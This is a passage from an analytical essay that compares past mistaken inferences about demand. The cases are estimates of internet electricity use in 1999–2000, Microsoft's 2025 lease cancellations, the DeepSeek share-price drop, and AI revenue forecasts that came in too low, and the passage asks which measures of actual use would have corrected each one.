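With routers and manufacturing included, the corrections cut the total from 295 TWh by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of American electricity. Some of the corrections were assumptions. For instance, nobody knew how many websites an average server held, and Koomey and colleagues chose five as a cautious figure. But Mills had counted every site as a server, and even at two sites per server, web servers would have used 5.3 TWh, a tenth of Mills' figure. Mills had also assumed that a typical mainframe drew nearly as much power as one of the world's largest supercomputers.

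Mills defended the result before Congress in February 2000 by pointing out that companies had installed more than $1 trillion of hardware in three years, all of which used electricity. Koomey (2000) replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* that buyers were spending more on mainframes than ten years earlier, while the power each machine used had fallen by more than half. Converting AI spending into gigawatts would fail in the same way if the price of chips per watt stopped being stable.

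National electricity totals also supported Koomey's corrections. Retail electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, then by 2.1% a year as internet use grew rapidly. If the internet had gone from nothing to 8% of consumption in five years, it would have accounted for about four-fifths of all growth at that rate. This was possible in principle, since growth in other uses might have slowed, so Koomey treated the totals as supporting evidence and relied on the measured power of individual machines for proof.

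Mills' forecast proved too high. Government figures show that electricity sales rose slowly until 2007 and over the next 12 years grew only about 1% in total. Berkeley Lab, where Koomey had worked, estimated that data centres used about 1.8% of American electricity in 2014, as more efficient servers offset most of the growth in computing. Their share rose to 4.7% in 2024, but a utility that had built enough capacity to meet Mills' forecast would have waited decades for the demand.

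### Microsoft's leases and DeepSeek's model

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases totalling a few hundred megawatts with at least two data-centre operators. In March they raised their estimate to about 2 GW of American and European projects abandoned over six months. They concluded that Microsoft had more capacity coming than its demand forecasts required. Microsoft had also paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January. Its capital spending then dipped from $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $21.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which seemed to support the analysts' conclusion.

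TD Cowen's notes contained evidence against a general fall in demand. Google and Meta had taken over some of the abandoned capacity, and the analysts attributed much of the pullback to Microsoft's decision not to host more of OpenAI's training. OpenAI was meanwhile arranging to get that computing from Oracle and others.

| Date | Microsoft |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Spends $21.4 billion; Azure revenue grows by 33% over the year |
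| September 2025 | Announces another $4 billion for a second data centre at the Wisconsin site |
| September 2025 | Agrees to rent at least $17.4 billion of computing from the neocloud Nebius |
| October–December 2025 | Spends $37.5 billion and adds about 1 GW of capacity |
| July–September 2026 | Spends $45.2 billion; Azure revenue grows by 48% over the year |

Quarterly spending more than doubled in eighteen months. The cancellations may still have been an early sign of a shortage at Microsoft, which did not have enough finished buildings by late 2025. They reflected reduced supply at that one company, but many readers thought demand was falling across the industry.

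DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, caused a bigger shock. It had estimated the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million chip-hours at a rental price of $2 each. This excluded earlier experiments and staff. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to the best American ones. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. Investors who sold reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, Nvidia's customers had ordered too many.

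Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in one quarter to $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later. World AI computing capacity grew about 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. Satya Nadella had predicted this growth just after the first of those quarters, citing the Jevons paradox. The growth is consistent with the paradox but does not show that cheaper models caused the extra demand, since agents and reasoning models that write long chains of text were spreading at the same time.

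Higher spending alone would be weak evidence that the pessimists of 2025 were wrong. Telecoms carriers also kept building for about two years after Coffman and Odlyzko's first estimate, so anyone judging by investment in early 2000 would have concluded that the two researchers were wrong. Stronger evidence against the pessimists is that Azure's revenue began growing faster, and that rents for ageing chips rose from late 2025 even though supply was growing fast. Neither fact settles whether the data centres planned since then will find customers.

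### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The clearest economic result concerns revenue:

| Forecaster | Forecast of annualised revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with strong records on political questions | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
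| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| Benjamin Todd | $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 | Not yet known; Todd thinks it may be too high |

The superforecasters' estimate was too low regardless of how the dispute over OpenAI's sales accounting is resolved. Even with the lower figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI, the two companies had reached roughly $115 billion by the end of September. Forecasts of spending were also too low, at least for Alphabet, whose first plan for 2026 was about 50% above what analysts had expected.

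The forecasts came from Todd's own March 2025 article, a forecasting panel Todd joined that August, a survey of AI researchers, and well-known public predictions such as *AI 2027*, so they are not a random sample. Other people would have picked differently, and someone who had been too optimistic might have been less keen to publish the comparison. Todd did include a forecast that may prove too high, which counts in the comparison's favour.

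The misses also had a common cause, so they are far from independent. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. *AI 2027* was low on revenue but high elsewhere. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, found that progress on its quantitative measures as a whole ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75%.

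### Which signals came first, and would a measure of use have helped?

| Case | Proxy | Inference | Measure of use available then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Network capacity, carriers' statements | Traffic grows 12-fold a year | Traffic at exchange points and on academic networks |
| Internet electricity | Machine counts, assumed power | 8% of US electricity | Measured power of typical machines |
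| Microsoft | Cancelled leases, a paused site | Demand is falling | Azure revenue; token counts from April 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Cost of one training run, share prices | The world needs fewer chips | Token counts, for current use only |
| Revenue forecasts | Earlier trends | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | None for future use |

In telecoms, construction ran years ahead of traffic, and bandwidth prices collapsed only after carriers had spent the money. National electricity sales were also a late indicator, and Koomey expected to need several more years of sales data for positive proof. In 2025, share prices moved within a day, but in the wrong direction. Chip rental prices would have been misleading for longer, because they were still falling in the middle of the year and began rising only towards the end.

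Measures of use available at the time would have corrected the first two errors. Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimate was public by 1998, and Koomey's team had metered its own office printer. People ignored the traffic data partly because the larger number suited them. Dreazen quotes Odlyzko as saying that times were good, "so why question it?"

Within weeks, Microsoft released figures that were hard to reconcile with falling demand. In April 2025 it said it had processed more than 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter, five times as many as a year earlier, although tokens vary in how much computing they take. The figures did not show how many chips customers would want once each token needed fewer of them, which was the question DeepSeek had raised. Records of present use cannot settle that question or establish what revenue will be in two years.

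These cases can't be used to estimate how often such inferences are wrong. People remember the telecoms crash because it was a disaster, but they don't remember an analyst who correctly inferred factory output from electricity use in an ordinary year. The cases also differ in what went wrong, from a false growth rate to a misread lease. Even if they were a random sample of four, with two overestimates and two underestimates, the true share of overestimates could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.
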